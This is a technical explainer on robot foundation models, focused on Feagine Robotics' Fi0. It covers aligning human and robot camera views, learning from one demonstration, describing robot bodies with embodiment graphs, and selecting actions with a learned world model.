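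Prediction across views can use another network, p, to predict the robot's vector from the human one. Its loss might be the average of ‖p(uᵢ) − vᵢ‖², the squared distance between the predicted vector and the real one. Used alone, this loss can fall to zero if the encoders output the same vector for every image, which would make the vectors useless. The contrastive loss rules this out, because identical vectors give every match a probability of 1/N and keep that loss at log N, about 1.1 for three moments.

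The choice of wrong matches also affects what the encoders learn. If the N moments come from N different rooms, the encoders can find the right pairs by the wallpaper. Moments from a single recording have the same wallpaper, so the encoders have to use what changes, such as whether the fingers have closed. But if two moments are only a tenth of a second apart, they may show nearly the same state, and the loss will still push their vectors apart.

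Another problem is finding pairs. Two cameras that record the same performance provide them automatically, but a person's demonstration and a later robot run are not synchronised. Chen and colleagues inserted images from the robot's camera into the human video and trained their model, ViVLA, to find where in the sequence they belonged, which requires it to recognise the same stage of a task in both. They also generated 89,736 pairs by rendering scenes of a robot arm doing the tasks shown in 7,421 videos of people, and got another 803,175 by matching similar tasks in existing datasets.

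Alignment can also discard useful information that only one camera records. The contrastive loss rewards the encoder only for keeping what helps match the two views, which is mostly what both cameras can see. If the cube slips between the robot's fingers, the wrist camera may record it, but in the human demonstration the back of the hand would hide a similar slip from the head camera. The encoder therefore has little reason to keep information about slipping. Feagine Robotics says that robots' experience of slips and collisions should improve how the model interprets human demonstrations. That would probably require the encoder to keep some information specific to each view as well as what they share.

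### Training robots on human video

The clearest evidence that robots can use head-camera recordings comes from Physical Intelligence, the American company behind the π0 model. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) treated people as one more kind of robot. They recorded 14 hours of people doing four tasks with cameras on their heads and wrists. Software tracked 17 points on each hand, and the researchers used the position and angle of the palm, middle finger and ring finger as if they were a gripper's. Because the opening and closing of the hand is hard to judge from video, they left it out and took that part of the skill from robot data.

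They then fine-tuned π0.5, a successor to π0, on an equal mix of this human data and robot data for the most similar task. In each case, only the human videos contained the new element.

| Task | New element | Score with robot data only | Score with human video added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | An unfamiliar home | 32 | 71 |
| Tidying a dresser | An unfamiliar home | 25 | 50 |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53 | 63 |
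| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57 | 78 |

The egg-sorting task is the closest to what Feagine wants. The robot had already learned in earlier training to pick up eggs and put them in cartons, but its own data had no examples of sorting them. Without the human videos, it distributed the eggs more or less at random, so the sorting rule came from the videos.

However, this worked only after broad pretraining. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with versions of the model pretrained on less varied robot data. With none of that data or a quarter of its variety, the human videos did not help. With three quarters or more, the gains were substantial, and they grew again when pretraining also included many other types of robot. On the dresser task, human video may even have done some harm when pretraining was less varied.

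The same experiment is relevant to whether the Cross-view World Encoder needs an alignment loss, because Kareer and colleagues didn't use one. With little pretraining, the model's vectors for human and robot data formed separate groups. As the variety of data increased, the groups began to overlap and scores rose, though this doesn't prove that one caused the other. A very large and varied dataset may therefore make explicit alignment unnecessary. For a young company with less data, an alignment loss seems sensible, and Kareer and colleagues note that earlier researchers with smaller datasets added one for the same reason.

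For clearing the table, fine-tuning on recordings from the target robot worked clearly better than fine-tuning on human video, although human video did almost as well for the eggs and the dresser. All of these results depended on hours of video and on changes to the model's parameters, so they support the idea of carrying experience from a human view to a robot, but not the claim that one demonstration is enough.

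### Using one demonstration at run time

Putting a demonstration into a model's input does not guarantee that the model will use it. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites earlier work that found no overall gain from a single demonstration when a general language model directly controls the robot. The paper also points out that most systems present the whole demonstration once, at the start, although a robot may make hundreds of decisions that depend on different parts of it.

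*RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that a robot could pass only by using a video of a human demonstration. A two-armed robot had to assemble toy electrical circuits, which came in 80 configurations that differed in parts and order of assembly. The researchers trained the model on 20 of these, pairing robot recordings with 5 to 20 human videos for each configuration. In the test, a person assembled an unfamiliar configuration by hand, someone reset the scene, and the robot received the instruction "assemble circuit", which was the same for all configurations. It built the right circuit in 6 of 10 trials. A comparison model with a simpler kind of memory never did, because it picked up the wrong parts or assembled them in the wrong order.

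Ten trials leave the true success rate uncertain, somewhere between roughly 26 and 88 per cent, but a gap of six to none is unlikely to be luck. The test was easier than Feagine's in one respect. The person worked in front of the idle robot, apparently in view of the robot's own cameras, so the model did not have to translate from a head camera. It also differs in method, since RoboTTT does change some parameters while it runs. These "fast weights", W, belong to a small network f inside the model, and at each time step t the model updates them by

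W_t = W_{t−1} − η∇‖f(k_t) − v_t‖²

where k_t and v_t are two vectors that the model calculates from its current input. The update makes f better at producing v_t when it receives k_t, so f works as a memory that the policy can consult later. The rest of the model stays fixed, and W returns to its starting value before each new run. Fi0 is supposed to need no such updates.

Two American companies reported systems in August 2026 that come closer to Feagine's claim for Fi0. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* describes a model that was given its tasks only through demonstrations throughout pretraining. In one trial, Skild's staff filmed a person potting a plant, a task that was not in the training data, and the robot began the task 11 minutes after filming started. With 100,000 hours of training data, S1 succeeded in 66 per cent of the steps in unfamiliar tasks after one demonstration, while a similar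 model given instructions in words succeeded in 9 per cent.

Skild AI scored each step separately, and people stepped in after failures so that the robot could attempt the remaining steps. If each step had an independent 66 per cent chance of success, the robot would finish a ten-step task without help less than 2 per cent of the time. The comparison with the language model is still informative, because both models had the same data and the same help. The comparison with fine-tuning is also informative, because the language model needed about 380 demonstrations of a new task to match what S1 did with one, but with 2,000 it reached 86 per cent and overtook S1.

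Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports a similar trade-off. GEN-1.5 succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts at ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. Ten steps of fine-tuning on about 50 demonstrations per task raised this to 83 per cent. Most of its demonstrations came from people using handheld grippers, which record movements in a form close to the robot's own. The company says the model can also copy bare hands "in some cases", when the robot's cameras film the person.

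Generalist did not train GEN-1.5 specifically to learn from demonstrations, and attributes the ability to the scale of pretraining. Skild trained for it explicitly and stresses the variety of tasks. Fi0, with its separate Skill Encoder, and ViVLA are both closer to Skild's approach. Chen and colleagues report improvements of more than 38 per cent for ViVLA on unfamiliar real-world tasks after one human video.

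### How varied the training has to be

Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) trained much smaller models under controlled conditions to find out what makes this kind of learning possible (*What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*). In one experiment, a simulated robot learned from 2,000 computer-generated drawings, then copied 50 new drawings by people from one demonstration each. Its error was 80.7 per cent lower than that of a model given only a picture of the finished drawing. For a fixed number of demonstrations, many tasks with a few examples each worked better than a few tasks with many examples. The error kept falling until the training set reached about 1,000 different drawings.

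The opposite case was a real robot that had learned only three ways of folding a sweater. It made the right fold in 74 of 75 attempts when instructed in words, but in only 59 when shown a demonstration. It often carried out the wrong fold quite competently, so its problem was recognising which fold the demonstration called for. Skild AI found something similar on familiar tasks, where language did better than demonstrations with 1,000 hours of data (53 against 43 per cent), but demonstrations did better with more data. A video contains far more detail than a short instruction, and a model needs many different tasks to learn which details matter.

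Patel and colleagues also examined what the model used from each demonstration. When picking up and placing objects, it relied mainly on milestones, such as the next object to grasp or the place to put it. This supports Feagine's design, because skill tokens are meant to hold similar information. In drawing, however, the model followed the demonstration almost continuously, and it performed worse when the researchers removed the recorded actions or kept less than one image per second. A line drawing is the path of the pen, so an encoder that keeps only stages and contacts would lose most of the task. Skill tokens could still work for drawing if they recorded the pen's path as a change to the object, but they would need much more detail than they do for the cube.

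These demonstrations also included robot-style actions, recorded with a computer mouse or a handheld gripper. A head-mounted camera doesn't record such actions, so Fi0 has to infer them from the hand's movement or learn without them.

### When one demonstration is not enough

One demonstration is most likely to suffice when the robot already has the necessary movements and lacks only information that a camera can record, such as which parts to use and in what order. The circuits and the plant pot mostly fit this description. The scene can also differ considerably from the recording. Skild AI moved objects by up to 30 cm and replaced them with others that served the same purpose, without much loss of performance. The success rate fell significantly only when the new layout forced the robot to do half of its actions with the other arm. Fi0 could have the same problem, since moving from a human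 hand to a soft arm can change the plan of movement at least as much.

A demonstration often leaves out information about forces, because video shows them only indirectly. To hold a cube of mass m between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least mg/(2μ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the coefficient of friction. For a 100 g cube, this is about 1 newton if μ is 0.5, and about 5 newtons if the cube is slippery and μ is 0.1. The two grasps look almost the same on camera. A robot that copies the gentler grasp will drop the slippery cube, and one that always squeezes hard will crush a paper cup. Huang and colleagues note that a robot can learn about friction or a tight fit from its own attempts, which would let it correct its grip after the first slip.

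A single demonstration can also fit several goals. *ICLR* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from demonstrations in context, raises this problem with models that map demonstrated actions directly to new ones and describes it as worst in cluttered scenes. If a person puts a red cube into a bowl while a blue cube lies nearby, the goal might be to move that red cube, to move anything red, or to clear the table one object at a time. A second demonstration with a different layout would rule out some of these goals, as would a few words, which Fi0 can take as input along with the demonstration.

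Strong biases learned in training can make the ambiguity worse. If nearly every bowl in the training data ended up with something in it, the model may fill the bowl even when the person only moved it aside. A simple check is to keep the scene the same and change only the demonstration. If the robot's behaviour doesn't change, the model isn't using the demonstration.

Even a clear demonstration won't help if the model has never learned the necessary movements. Patel and colleagues' unfamiliar tabletop tasks only recombined familiar skills, so they don't show whether one demonstration could teach an entirely new skill. Skild offers some evidence that it can. S1 flipped a pancake and pressed a filter into a funnel, which the company describes as completely new behaviours, but it had a vast range of related movements to draw on. Generalist AI likens such rapid learning to "reminding the model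 of something it nearly knows". A person's demonstration never includes a soft arm bending under load, so Fi0 must have learned how to move A01 or A03 from its earlier training.

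## How the model is told which body it controls

A model whose training covers several arms has to know which of them it is moving. Developers usually give each robot a label. With three robots, the model might receive one of these vectors:

A01 = (1, 0, 0)

A02 = (0, 1, 0)

A03 = (0, 0, 1)

Any two of the labels are √2 apart. A fourth label, for a humanoid, would be as far from A01's label as A02's is, even though A02 is nearly an A01 with a second segment.

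A model can still learn that two robots with different labels need similar movements, but only from data on both. Suppose Feagine built a one-segment arm 20 cm long. To move its tip 1 cm sideways from a straight position, the new arm would have to bend by about 0.10 radians, while A01 has to bend by about 0.17. A model given each arm's length as a number could learn from other arms how length affects the bend, and apply that to the new one. A model that relies on labels would not have seen the new arm's label in training, so it would have to work out the difference from camera images and sensor readings.

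Another common device is a separate output layer for each robot. The shared part of the model computes a vector h, and the layer for robot r turns it into a command:

a = W_r h

Here W_r is a table of learned numbers with one row for each number in the command, so A01's table has two rows and A02's has four. This handles commands of different lengths, but a new arm needs a new table and data to train it. *X-VLA* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out another weakness, that these layers act only at the end. Unless the shared part can identify the robot from the images, it may already have chosen a path round the jug that A01 can't follow.

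### A learned prompt for each robot

X-VLA replaces the label with a "soft prompt", a small set of vectors that the model receives with the images and the instruction. Each data source has its own set. The vectors start as random numbers, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model. Zheng and colleagues trained X-VLA on 290,000 recordings from seven hardware set-ups. The prompts and the few other parts that differ between set-ups make up 0.04 per cent of the model's parameters.

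Telling the model which body it controls does seem necessary, because simply mixing the data made performance worse. In a simulated test on the WidowX arm, an early version of the model succeeded in 39.6 per cent of attempts without the mixed data and 25.0 per cent with it. Better data processing and a redesigned model raised the success rate to 64.6 per cent, and adding soft prompts raised it to 73.8 per cent.

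The researchers also tried describing each robot in words. Their descriptions named the robot, the camera position and the recording rate, but didn't give any lengths or describe the joints, so they were little more than labels in English. Training was steadier with soft prompts than with these descriptions, but the comparison doesn't show how well a proper physical description would have worked.

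Learned prompts can reflect similarities between robot set-ups. Two set-ups used the same Franka arm and differed only in which camera gave the main view, and their prompts were intermingled after training. When Zheng and colleagues reused a UR5 arm's prompt on the unfamiliar WidowX arm, the model adapted quickly at first but ended up performing worse than with a prompt trained for the WidowX. So a new robot still needs its own demonstrations and training. For one new arm, the researchers collected 200 demonstrations of a single task.

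A prompt can also capture quirks that a written description would miss because nobody thought to record them, such as a slightly slack cable. Even so, Zheng and colleagues name universal descriptions of robot structure as a promising next step, because such descriptions would make a model less dependent on data from each new robot. Fi0's Embodiment Graph is an attempt at such a description.

### The Embodiment Graph

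Feagine Robotics represents the robot's body as an Embodiment Graph, a set of nodes with edges joining some of them. The graph includes the robot's structure, segments, size, sensors, actuation, current state and end effector (the gripper or tool). A graph encoder turns all of this into Body Tokens.

Feagine has not published the encoder or the exact contents of the graph, so the following table is only an illustration. It assumes that A03 has three equal segments, that each segment has two motors and one IMU, as on the Hong Kong arm, and that both arms carry a gripper and a wrist camera.

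| Node | Fixed information | Live information | Number in A01 | Number in A03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | How it is mounted | Position, if it moves | 1 | 1 |
| Segment | Length, stiffness, bending limit | Bend θ and direction φ | 1 (12 cm) | 3 (16.7 cm each) |
| Motor | Maximum torque | Cable wound in | 2 | 6 |
| Shape sensor | Type and place | Latest reading | 1 | 3 |
| Camera | Place and field of view | – | 1 | 1 |
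| Gripper | Maximum opening and force | Current opening | 1 | 1 |

Edges join the base to the lowest segment, each segment to the next, and the top segment to the gripper. Other edges join each motor and shape sensor to its segment, and the camera to the gripper. A01's graph therefore has 7 nodes and 6 edges, and A03's has 15 nodes and 14 edges. A02's graph differs from A01's only in having one more segment, two more motors, one more sensor and different lengths, so the input already reflects the resemblance between the two arms.

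Choosing the edges takes some thought in a tendon-driven arm. The cable that bends A03's top segment runs through the lower two, so the cable's friction depends on how far those two bend. The edges above connect the motor directly only to the top segment, so the encoder has to account for the lower ones through the chain. A designer could instead add an edge from the motor to every segment its cable passes through.

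### One step of a graph encoder

Many encoders of this kind are transformers, the type of neural network used in language models. A transformer updates each vector by mixing in information from the others, a process called attention. Patel and Song (2024), in *GET-Zero*, adapted it to robot hands by making the mixture depend on how far apart two joints are in the graph. In slightly simplified form, and applied here to the illustrative graphs, one step is

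sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d + b(D(i, j))

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

hᵢ′ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- hᵢ is the current vector for node i, computed at first from the information in the table, and hᵢ′ is its new value.
- qᵢ, kᵢ and vᵢ are three vectors that the model computes from hᵢ by multiplying it by three learned matrices. The dot product qᵢ · kⱼ measures how relevant node j is to node i, and vⱼ is what node j contributes.
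- d is the number of entries in qᵢ, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with it.
- D(i, j) is the number of edges on the shortest path between the two nodes, and b is a short list of learned numbers, one for each distance.
- wᵢⱼ is the share of node j in the new vector for node i. For each i, the shares add up to 1.

This example covers only the chain from base to gripper. It assumes that all the dot products are zero and that b is 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1 for distances of 0 to 4. In A03, the gripper's new vector consists of 43 per cent of its own contribution, 26 per cent of the top segment's, 16 per cent of the middle one's, 10 per cent of the lowest one's and 6 per cent of the base's. In A01, the shares are 51 per cent for the gripper, 31 per cent for the segment and 19 per cent for the base. Both arms use the same list b, so an extra segment needs no new parameters.

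In a trained encoder the dot products would differ from zero, and a distant node could outweigh a near one. The encoder would repeat the step several times with different learned matrices, which lets information about combinations of nodes build up. The final vectors, or a summary of them, would be the Body Tokens B. They complete the formula for the policy:

a = π_θ(o, l, z, B)

Fi0 also supplies the Body Tokens to the World Dynamics Model, because the same bend moves a cube further when the segment is longer.

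The closest published parallel is *ACE-Ego-0* (2026), a VLA that, like Fi0, learns from head-camera recordings of people as well as from robots. Its software builds a graph for each robot from a file in URDF, the standard format for listing a robot's rigid parts and the joints between them. Every joint becomes a node with 29 numbers describing properties such as its range of movement, place in the graph and distance from the end of each arm. The software builds each graph once and reuses it throughout training.

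### A body that changes during the task

A stored graph is enough for a rigid arm, because the lengths of its parts don't change and most policies already receive the current joint angles. Together, the lengths and angles determine the arm's shape almost exactly. A load can bend a soft arm while its motors stay still, as in the Hong Kong tests, so the motor positions are not enough to determine its shape. Fi0 therefore has to update the live part of the graph during the task, at least as often as it chooses a new action.

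In the illustrative graph, the live description of a segment consists of two angles, which are too few when contact bends the segment unevenly. The graph could divide the segment into several shorter nodes, each with its own bend, but the arm would then need sensors to measure those bends. URDF, the standard file format, has types for hinges and sliding joints but none for a part that bends along its length, so Feagine needs either its own kind of node or a chain of many small hinges that approximates a curve.

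A single reading of the arm's shape may also be too little. Because of the cables' hysteresis, the arm's response to the next command depends on how it last moved as well as on its current shape. Patel and Song's vector for each joint can include recent readings as well as current ones. *DexFormer 2.0* (2026), a policy for many combinations of arms and hands, includes a memory of recent steps. Fi0 probably needs something similar, either in the Body Tokens or elsewhere in the model.

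Feagine Robotics concludes that the state of a soft body becomes part of the state of the world. When A03 lifts a cube, the cube's weight bends the arm, which changes where the cube is. A prediction that covered only the cube and treated the arm's shape as fixed would get the cube's position wrong.

Live information can also be wrong. If a drifting sensor adds 10 degrees to the bend of A03's lowest segment, the model will plan for the wrong arm position, and the position error grows towards the tip. A label contains no measurements, so it can't have this problem. Training with deliberately noisy readings is a standard way to make a model less sensitive to noise.

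### Whether the description helps

Some of the clearest early evidence comes from the robot hands in GET-Zero. Patel and Song made 236 variants of a simulated four-fingered hand by removing joints. They trained a separate policy for each of 44 variants to turn a cube in the hand, then trained one transformer to imitate all 44 policies. On those 44 hands, the transformer turned the cube at 16.3 degrees per second, compared with 16.5 for the separate policies.

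On ten hands with unfamiliar arrangements of joints, the speed fell to about 10 degrees a second, still 16 per cent faster than the best comparison model, which received the position of each joint but not the connections between them. When the researchers instead lengthened some of the finger parts by 1.5 cm, which they had never done in training, the speed was 15.8 degrees a second. Changing the length therefore reduced the speed very little, while changing the number of joints reduced it by more than a third. Policies trained specifically for the ten unfamiliar hands reached 12 degrees a second, so the hands themselves do not explain the whole drop. Going from A01 to A03 changes both the length and the number of segments, and on this evidence the extra segments are harder to adapt to.

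The connections also helped the model work out the geometry of a new hand. A version trained only to predict joint positions had an average error of 0.8 mm on unfamiliar hands, compared with 8.0 mm without the connections. But all of these hands were variants of one design, and Patel and Song thought their model was unlikely to work on another make of hand.

Suzuki, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Morphology into Transformers for Cross-Robot Policy Learning*, added a similar description to π0.5. It included a separate vector for each joint, information on which joints are connected, and details such as their axes and limits. Across three simulated tasks with a Franka arm, the average success rate was 19.7 per cent without the description and 47.4 per cent with it. The improvement came entirely from the two tasks involving a can and a banana. In the third task, putting a cube in a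 bowl, which Feagine also uses as an example, success fell from 18.3 to 5.7 per cent.

The average also somewhat overstates how much the description helps. Suzuki and colleagues used an eighth of the available data and trained only part of the model. The unmodified π0.5 reached 66.3 per cent when they trained the whole model on all the data. The gains on other robots were small, from 24.7 to 28.0 per cent on a humanoid and from 17.5 to 20.7 per cent for one policy trained on two different arms. The tests covered only robots in the training data, so they don't show whether the description helps with a new one.

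The best way to use the graph is still unsettled, and for Fi0 this choice could matter as much as whether to use a graph at all. In tests by Suzuki and colleagues, a learned bias for distance, as in the formula above, gave 26.1 per cent, worse than the 36.0 per cent they got with no information about connections. They got better results by alternating layers in which joints exchange information only with their direct neighbours and layers in which they exchange it with all joints. *PolyMorph* (2026), a policy for walking robots, also uses the graph to restrict which parts of the body exchange information, while DexFormer 2.0 uses distances.

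### A million generated arms

The strongest result so far is from *OmniAct* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), which generated about a million rigid arms in simulation and trained one policy on the roughly 800,000 that had produced successful recordings. OmniAct's graph also gives each joint's position and axis of movement in three dimensions, as measured from each camera, so the model can relate a joint to an obstacle in the same picture.

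On simulated arms and scenes that were not in the training data, OmniAct succeeded in 63.0 per cent of attempts, compared with 57.9 per cent for a model trained on the same recordings without the graph. The difference is modest, probably because a model can infer a lot about an arm from images and joint readings.

The graph seemed to matter much more on an unusual body. Fan and colleagues tested both models on a real OpenYAM arm, which has a shorter reach than almost 99 per cent of the generated arms and carried a gripper new to both models. OmniAct completed 13 of 20 attempts to pick up an object and put it somewhere else, and the model without the graph completed none. On a Franka arm, which was more like the generated ones, OmniAct completed 14 of 20 and the other model 11. The gap on the OpenYAM is far too large to be chance, but a single unusual arm is not much to generalise from.

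OmniAct also changed its behaviour with the body, as Feagine wants Fi0 to do. When an object was at the limit of the Lite6 arm's short reach, the policy approached it from the side, with the gripper about 20 degrees from the table. On the OpenYAM arm, which could easily reach the same distance, the policy approached from above.

Other systems from 2026 leave the body out of the policy. Zha and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, trained a VLA to express its movements in ordinary language, with no robot-specific parts in the design, and reported an average success rate of over 50 per cent on new robots. When Fan and colleagues ran that model on their own arms, it succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts on the Franka and none on the OpenYAM. *KITE* (2026) describes a policy that predicts only the intended contacts with the object. A separate decoder, trained from the robot's kinematic model without demonstrations,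 turns these into commands for the robot. This is attractive for a company that keeps introducing new arms, and it resembles how 钛媒体 described Feagine's approach in June. But it has much the same weakness as the separate layer on Embuddy, because a policy with no information about the body can predict a contact that the arm can't make.

All of OmniAct's arms have hinges or sliding joints, and none bends along its length. OmniAct's results support the general idea of describing the body to the model, but a soft arm would be further from its training data than the OpenYAM was.

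### How many bodies a model needs

A graph encoder can accept a description of any arm, but it learns to interpret that description only from the bodies in its training. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) measured how much the number of training bodies matters. They generated 1,012 simulated walking robots with two, four or six legs and varied their part sizes, number of knees and joint limits. They trained a separate policy for each robot, then trained a single policy to imitate those policies, using up to 817 of the robots and keeping the rest for testing.

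The single policy earned an average reward of 18 on unfamiliar robots when trained on about 40 robots, 5 per cent of the training set, and nearly 30 when trained on all 817. More robots also meant more data, so the researchers tested the effect of data alone by recording more movement from each robot in the small set. Performance levelled off at about four times the original amount of data, so the extra bodies themselves accounted for much of the improvement.

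The number of bodies needed depended on the type of robot. For robots with four or six legs, the benefit levelled off at around 100 bodies. For humanoids, which fall over more easily, it was still growing at the largest number tested. The final policy could also control a real four-legged robot and a real humanoid without further training, though it did less well on the humanoid. When the researchers restricted one of the four-legged robot's knees, the policy held that leg further back and walked with a steady limp.

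Fan and colleagues found a similar trend for arms. Training on half of the generated arms lowered OmniAct's success rate by 6.5 percentage points, and training on an eighth lowered it by 26.8 points. But each arm contributed little more than one recording, so fewer arms also meant less data, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The check by Ai and colleagues is better evidence that variety itself matters.

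These figures don't establish a universal minimum number of training bodies. GET-Zero worked reasonably well with only 10 training hands, because the new hands recombined fingers it had seen in training. For OmniAct, whose arms differed in almost every way, 100,000 training arms were clearly too few.

### Soft arms as training bodies

Feagine argues that soft arms are especially good for teaching a model about bodies because they can differ gradually in length, stiffness and shape. The model can therefore learn how a small change in the body changes the right action. Rigid arms mostly come in a few separate types, such as six-axis, seven-axis and two-armed robots.

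GET-Zero's results give this some support. It coped far better with new lengths than with new arrangements of joints, which suggests that gradual differences are easier to learn. The number of segments is a whole number, but one can imagine a gradual transition even there. As A02's second segment became shorter, the arm would behave more like an arm with one segment.

Rigid arms can also be varied gradually. The middle 90 per cent of OmniAct's rigid arms had reaches spread between 0.86 and 1.74 metres, and Ai and colleagues scaled the limbs of their walking robots in the same way. Stretching a rigid arm in a simulator is as easy as stretching a soft one. But a soft arm also changes shape with load and contact during the task. This gives the model plenty of practice with changing body states, but bending an A03 doesn't show how a 70 cm arm would behave.

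The larger problem is that Feagine sells only three arms. Feagine Robotics writes that every additional length, segment count and configuration gives the model one more sample, and by that count the A series supplies three. Length and payload also rise with each extra segment, so the model can't easily separate the effects of the three. If it finds that it should approach a cube more slowly with A02 than with A01, and more slowly still with A03, it could learn to slow down for each extra segment or for each extra 19 cm or so of length. Both rules fit all three arms, but they give different speeds for a 50 cm arm with one segment.

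Feagine also uses soft robots with two or more arms. The three models can form six pairs, counting pairs of the same model. These pairs would teach Fi0 about dividing work between arms, but they contain no new lengths.

Holding some of A03's segments straight would be a cheaper way to separate length from segment count. With one segment held straight, the arm is still 50 cm long but can bend in only four independent directions, and with two held straight it can bend in only two. A03 has seven usable configurations, depending on which segments can move. This only approximates an arm with fewer segments, because a segment that the motors hold straight still sags under a load. The graph would therefore have to describe that segment as soft but not under the policy's control.

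Simulation could fill the gaps much more densely, since a developer can freely set the length and number of segments. The simulated arms would have to reproduce sag and cable friction well enough for what Fi0 learns on them to work on real arms. If they do, Fi0 may need a fairly manageable number of bodies, because the A series is a narrow family with one basic design. That number may be closer to the ten hands of GET-Zero or the hundred four-legged robots than to OmniAct's hundreds of thousands.

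Feagine's ambitions go beyond soft arms, however, and training on a narrow family of bodies prepares a model poorly for other kinds. Ai and colleagues trained some policies on only one class of walking robot and tested them on all three. The policy trained on the full mixture earned two to five times as much reward as these did. An encoder trained only on bending segments would not have learned what a hinge does, even if the graph describes the hinge correctly. For Fi0 to control rigid arms as well, its training would almost certainly have to include them.

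## Predicting the outcome of an action before taking it

Fi0 can determine from the description of A03's body that the arm can reach a cube behind a jug. Several movements may get it there, but some of them would knock the jug over. Feagine Robotics notes that geometrically possible paths can produce different contacts and leave a soft arm in different shapes. A path can also succeed at one step and make the next one harder. For example, A03 might grip the cube while the middle of the arm is wedged against the jug, and then be unable to lift. Fi0 therefore compares the likely results of several movements before the robot makes any of them.

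### From candidates to a movement

Fi0 first generates a set of candidate actions for the body it controls. The arm's length, degrees of freedom, current shape and reach limit what it can propose, so A01 and A03 get different candidates for the same cube. The World Dynamics Model (WDM) then predicts what each candidate would do:

s′ = f(s, B, a)

Here s is the current state of the scene, B stands for the Body Tokens, a is the candidate action, and s′ is the predicted next state. The prediction needs B because the same bend of 0.1 radians, spread evenly along the arm, moves the tip about 6 mm sideways on A01 and about 25 mm on A03.

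The WDM looks several time steps ahead by using each prediction as the starting point for the next one, a procedure called a rollout:

ŝ₁ = f(s₀, B₀, a₀)

ŝ₂ = f(ŝ₁, B̂₁, a₁)

The hats mark predicted values. B has one too, because the arm's shape changes during the rollout. According to Feagine, the predictions cover object motion, contacts and task progress.

Multi-Objective Action-World Assessment (MAWA) then scores each predicted future for progress, chance of success, physical risk and the model's uncertainty. If J is the combined score and each rollout has H steps, Fi0 chooses the candidate

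i* = argmaxᵢ J(ŝᵢ,₁, …, ŝᵢ,H)

which simply means the one with the highest score. The robot acts, takes new readings, and the loop starts again. Feagine wants Fi0 to compare actions by their results instead of relying only on their similarity to movements in the training data. On a new body this could matter a great deal, since the training data may contain no movement of that body to compare with.

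Engineers call this kind of loop model predictive control, and chemical plants have used it since the 1970s. The controller plans a series of actions, executes only the first, then plans again from new measurements. If A03 bends slightly less than predicted, the next plan starts from the arm's actual position. *MA-WAM* (2026), which describes a planner for several agents acting together, similarly explains that re-planning after every action starts each rollout from a real observation, so prediction errors build up only within one short plan.

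Traditional controllers of this type use equations engineers wrote, such as the constant-curvature model of a soft arm, but Fi0 has to learn f from data. It also chooses from a limited set of proposals, whereas many controllers search the whole range of possible actions. Feagine doesn't specify how much of the chosen proposal the robot executes before the loop repeats.

### How the scores could combine

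Feagine has not published how MAWA combines its four scores. The simplest method would be to add the two desirable quantities and subtract the two undesirable ones:

score = progress + success − risk − w × uncertainty

where w sets how much uncertainty counts. Suppose A03 can either move straight to the cube, passing close to the jug, or take a detour. All the numbers in this example are invented.

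| | Direct path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Chance of success | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Physical risk | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Uncertainty | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Score with w = 1 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Score with w = 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

With w = 1, the detour scores higher because its greater chance of success and much lower risk outweigh its slower progress. The two paths score equally at w = 3, and the direct path scores higher at w = 4.

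Here, a large penalty for uncertainty makes MAWA choose the path with six times the physical risk. The detour scores lower only because the model's predictions about it are less certain, perhaps because training included few examples of A03 in that shape. A fixed limit that rejected every candidate with a risk above 0.2 would rule out the direct path whatever the value of w. A limit would also help when every candidate is bad. Choosing the highest score always selects one of them, but with a limit the robot could stop or generate new candidates.

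Progress and success both tend to be high when the gripper ends up around the cube, so adding them partly counts the same thing twice.

WISE, a published selector described in *Seeing Through the Illusion* (Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2026), uses a similar sum. It gives each candidate three scores between 0 and 1 and adds them with equal weight. The first measures whether the commands are smooth and within the robot's limits, the second whether they match the movement in the predicted images, and the third how far the task advances. All three scores were highest for the same candidate in fewer than 8 per cent of decisions. The choice therefore usually depended on how the scores were combined, and the same is probably true of MAWA.

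MAWA's fourth criterion requires an estimate of the model's uncertainty. A common method is to make several predictions, either with separately trained versions of the model or with different random inputs, and measure how much they differ. For example, the uncertainty is low if five predictions place the cube within 2 mm of one another, and high if two of the five show it rolling off the table.

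### Where predictions go wrong

Errors grow over a rollout because each step starts from a prediction that is already slightly wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every step adds 2 mm of error and enlarges the existing error by 30 per cent:

eₙ = 1.3 eₙ₋₁ + 2 mm

The error is 18 mm after five steps and 85 mm after ten. Such a model might predict fairly well whether A03 will reach the cube, but not whether it will later get the cube into the bowl. Shorter rollouts reduce the error but can miss a bad consequence that comes later. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) report the same loss of accuracy over long rollouts, even though they trained their model partly on its own predictions to reduce that loss. They also note that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 plans of five steps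 and 10 billion of ten.

The WDM may also make a confident but wrong prediction about an unfamiliar body. If it has learned only from arms up to 50 cm long, it may underestimate how much a 70 cm arm sags. Several versions of the model may give the same wrong answer because they learned from the same arms, so their agreement would give MAWA a misleadingly low uncertainty. *Say, Dream, and Act* (2026) selects a strong video model as its predictor but warns that it may do worse with other robot bodies, new scenes and unfamiliar camera positions.

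Choosing the highest score makes overconfidence worse. If 16 equally good candidates have scores that each contain a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner will on average look about 0.18 better than it is, because selection favours scores that are too high. With four candidates, the figure is about 0.10. Generating more candidates gives Fi0 more chances to find both good actions and actions that the model wrongly rates as good.

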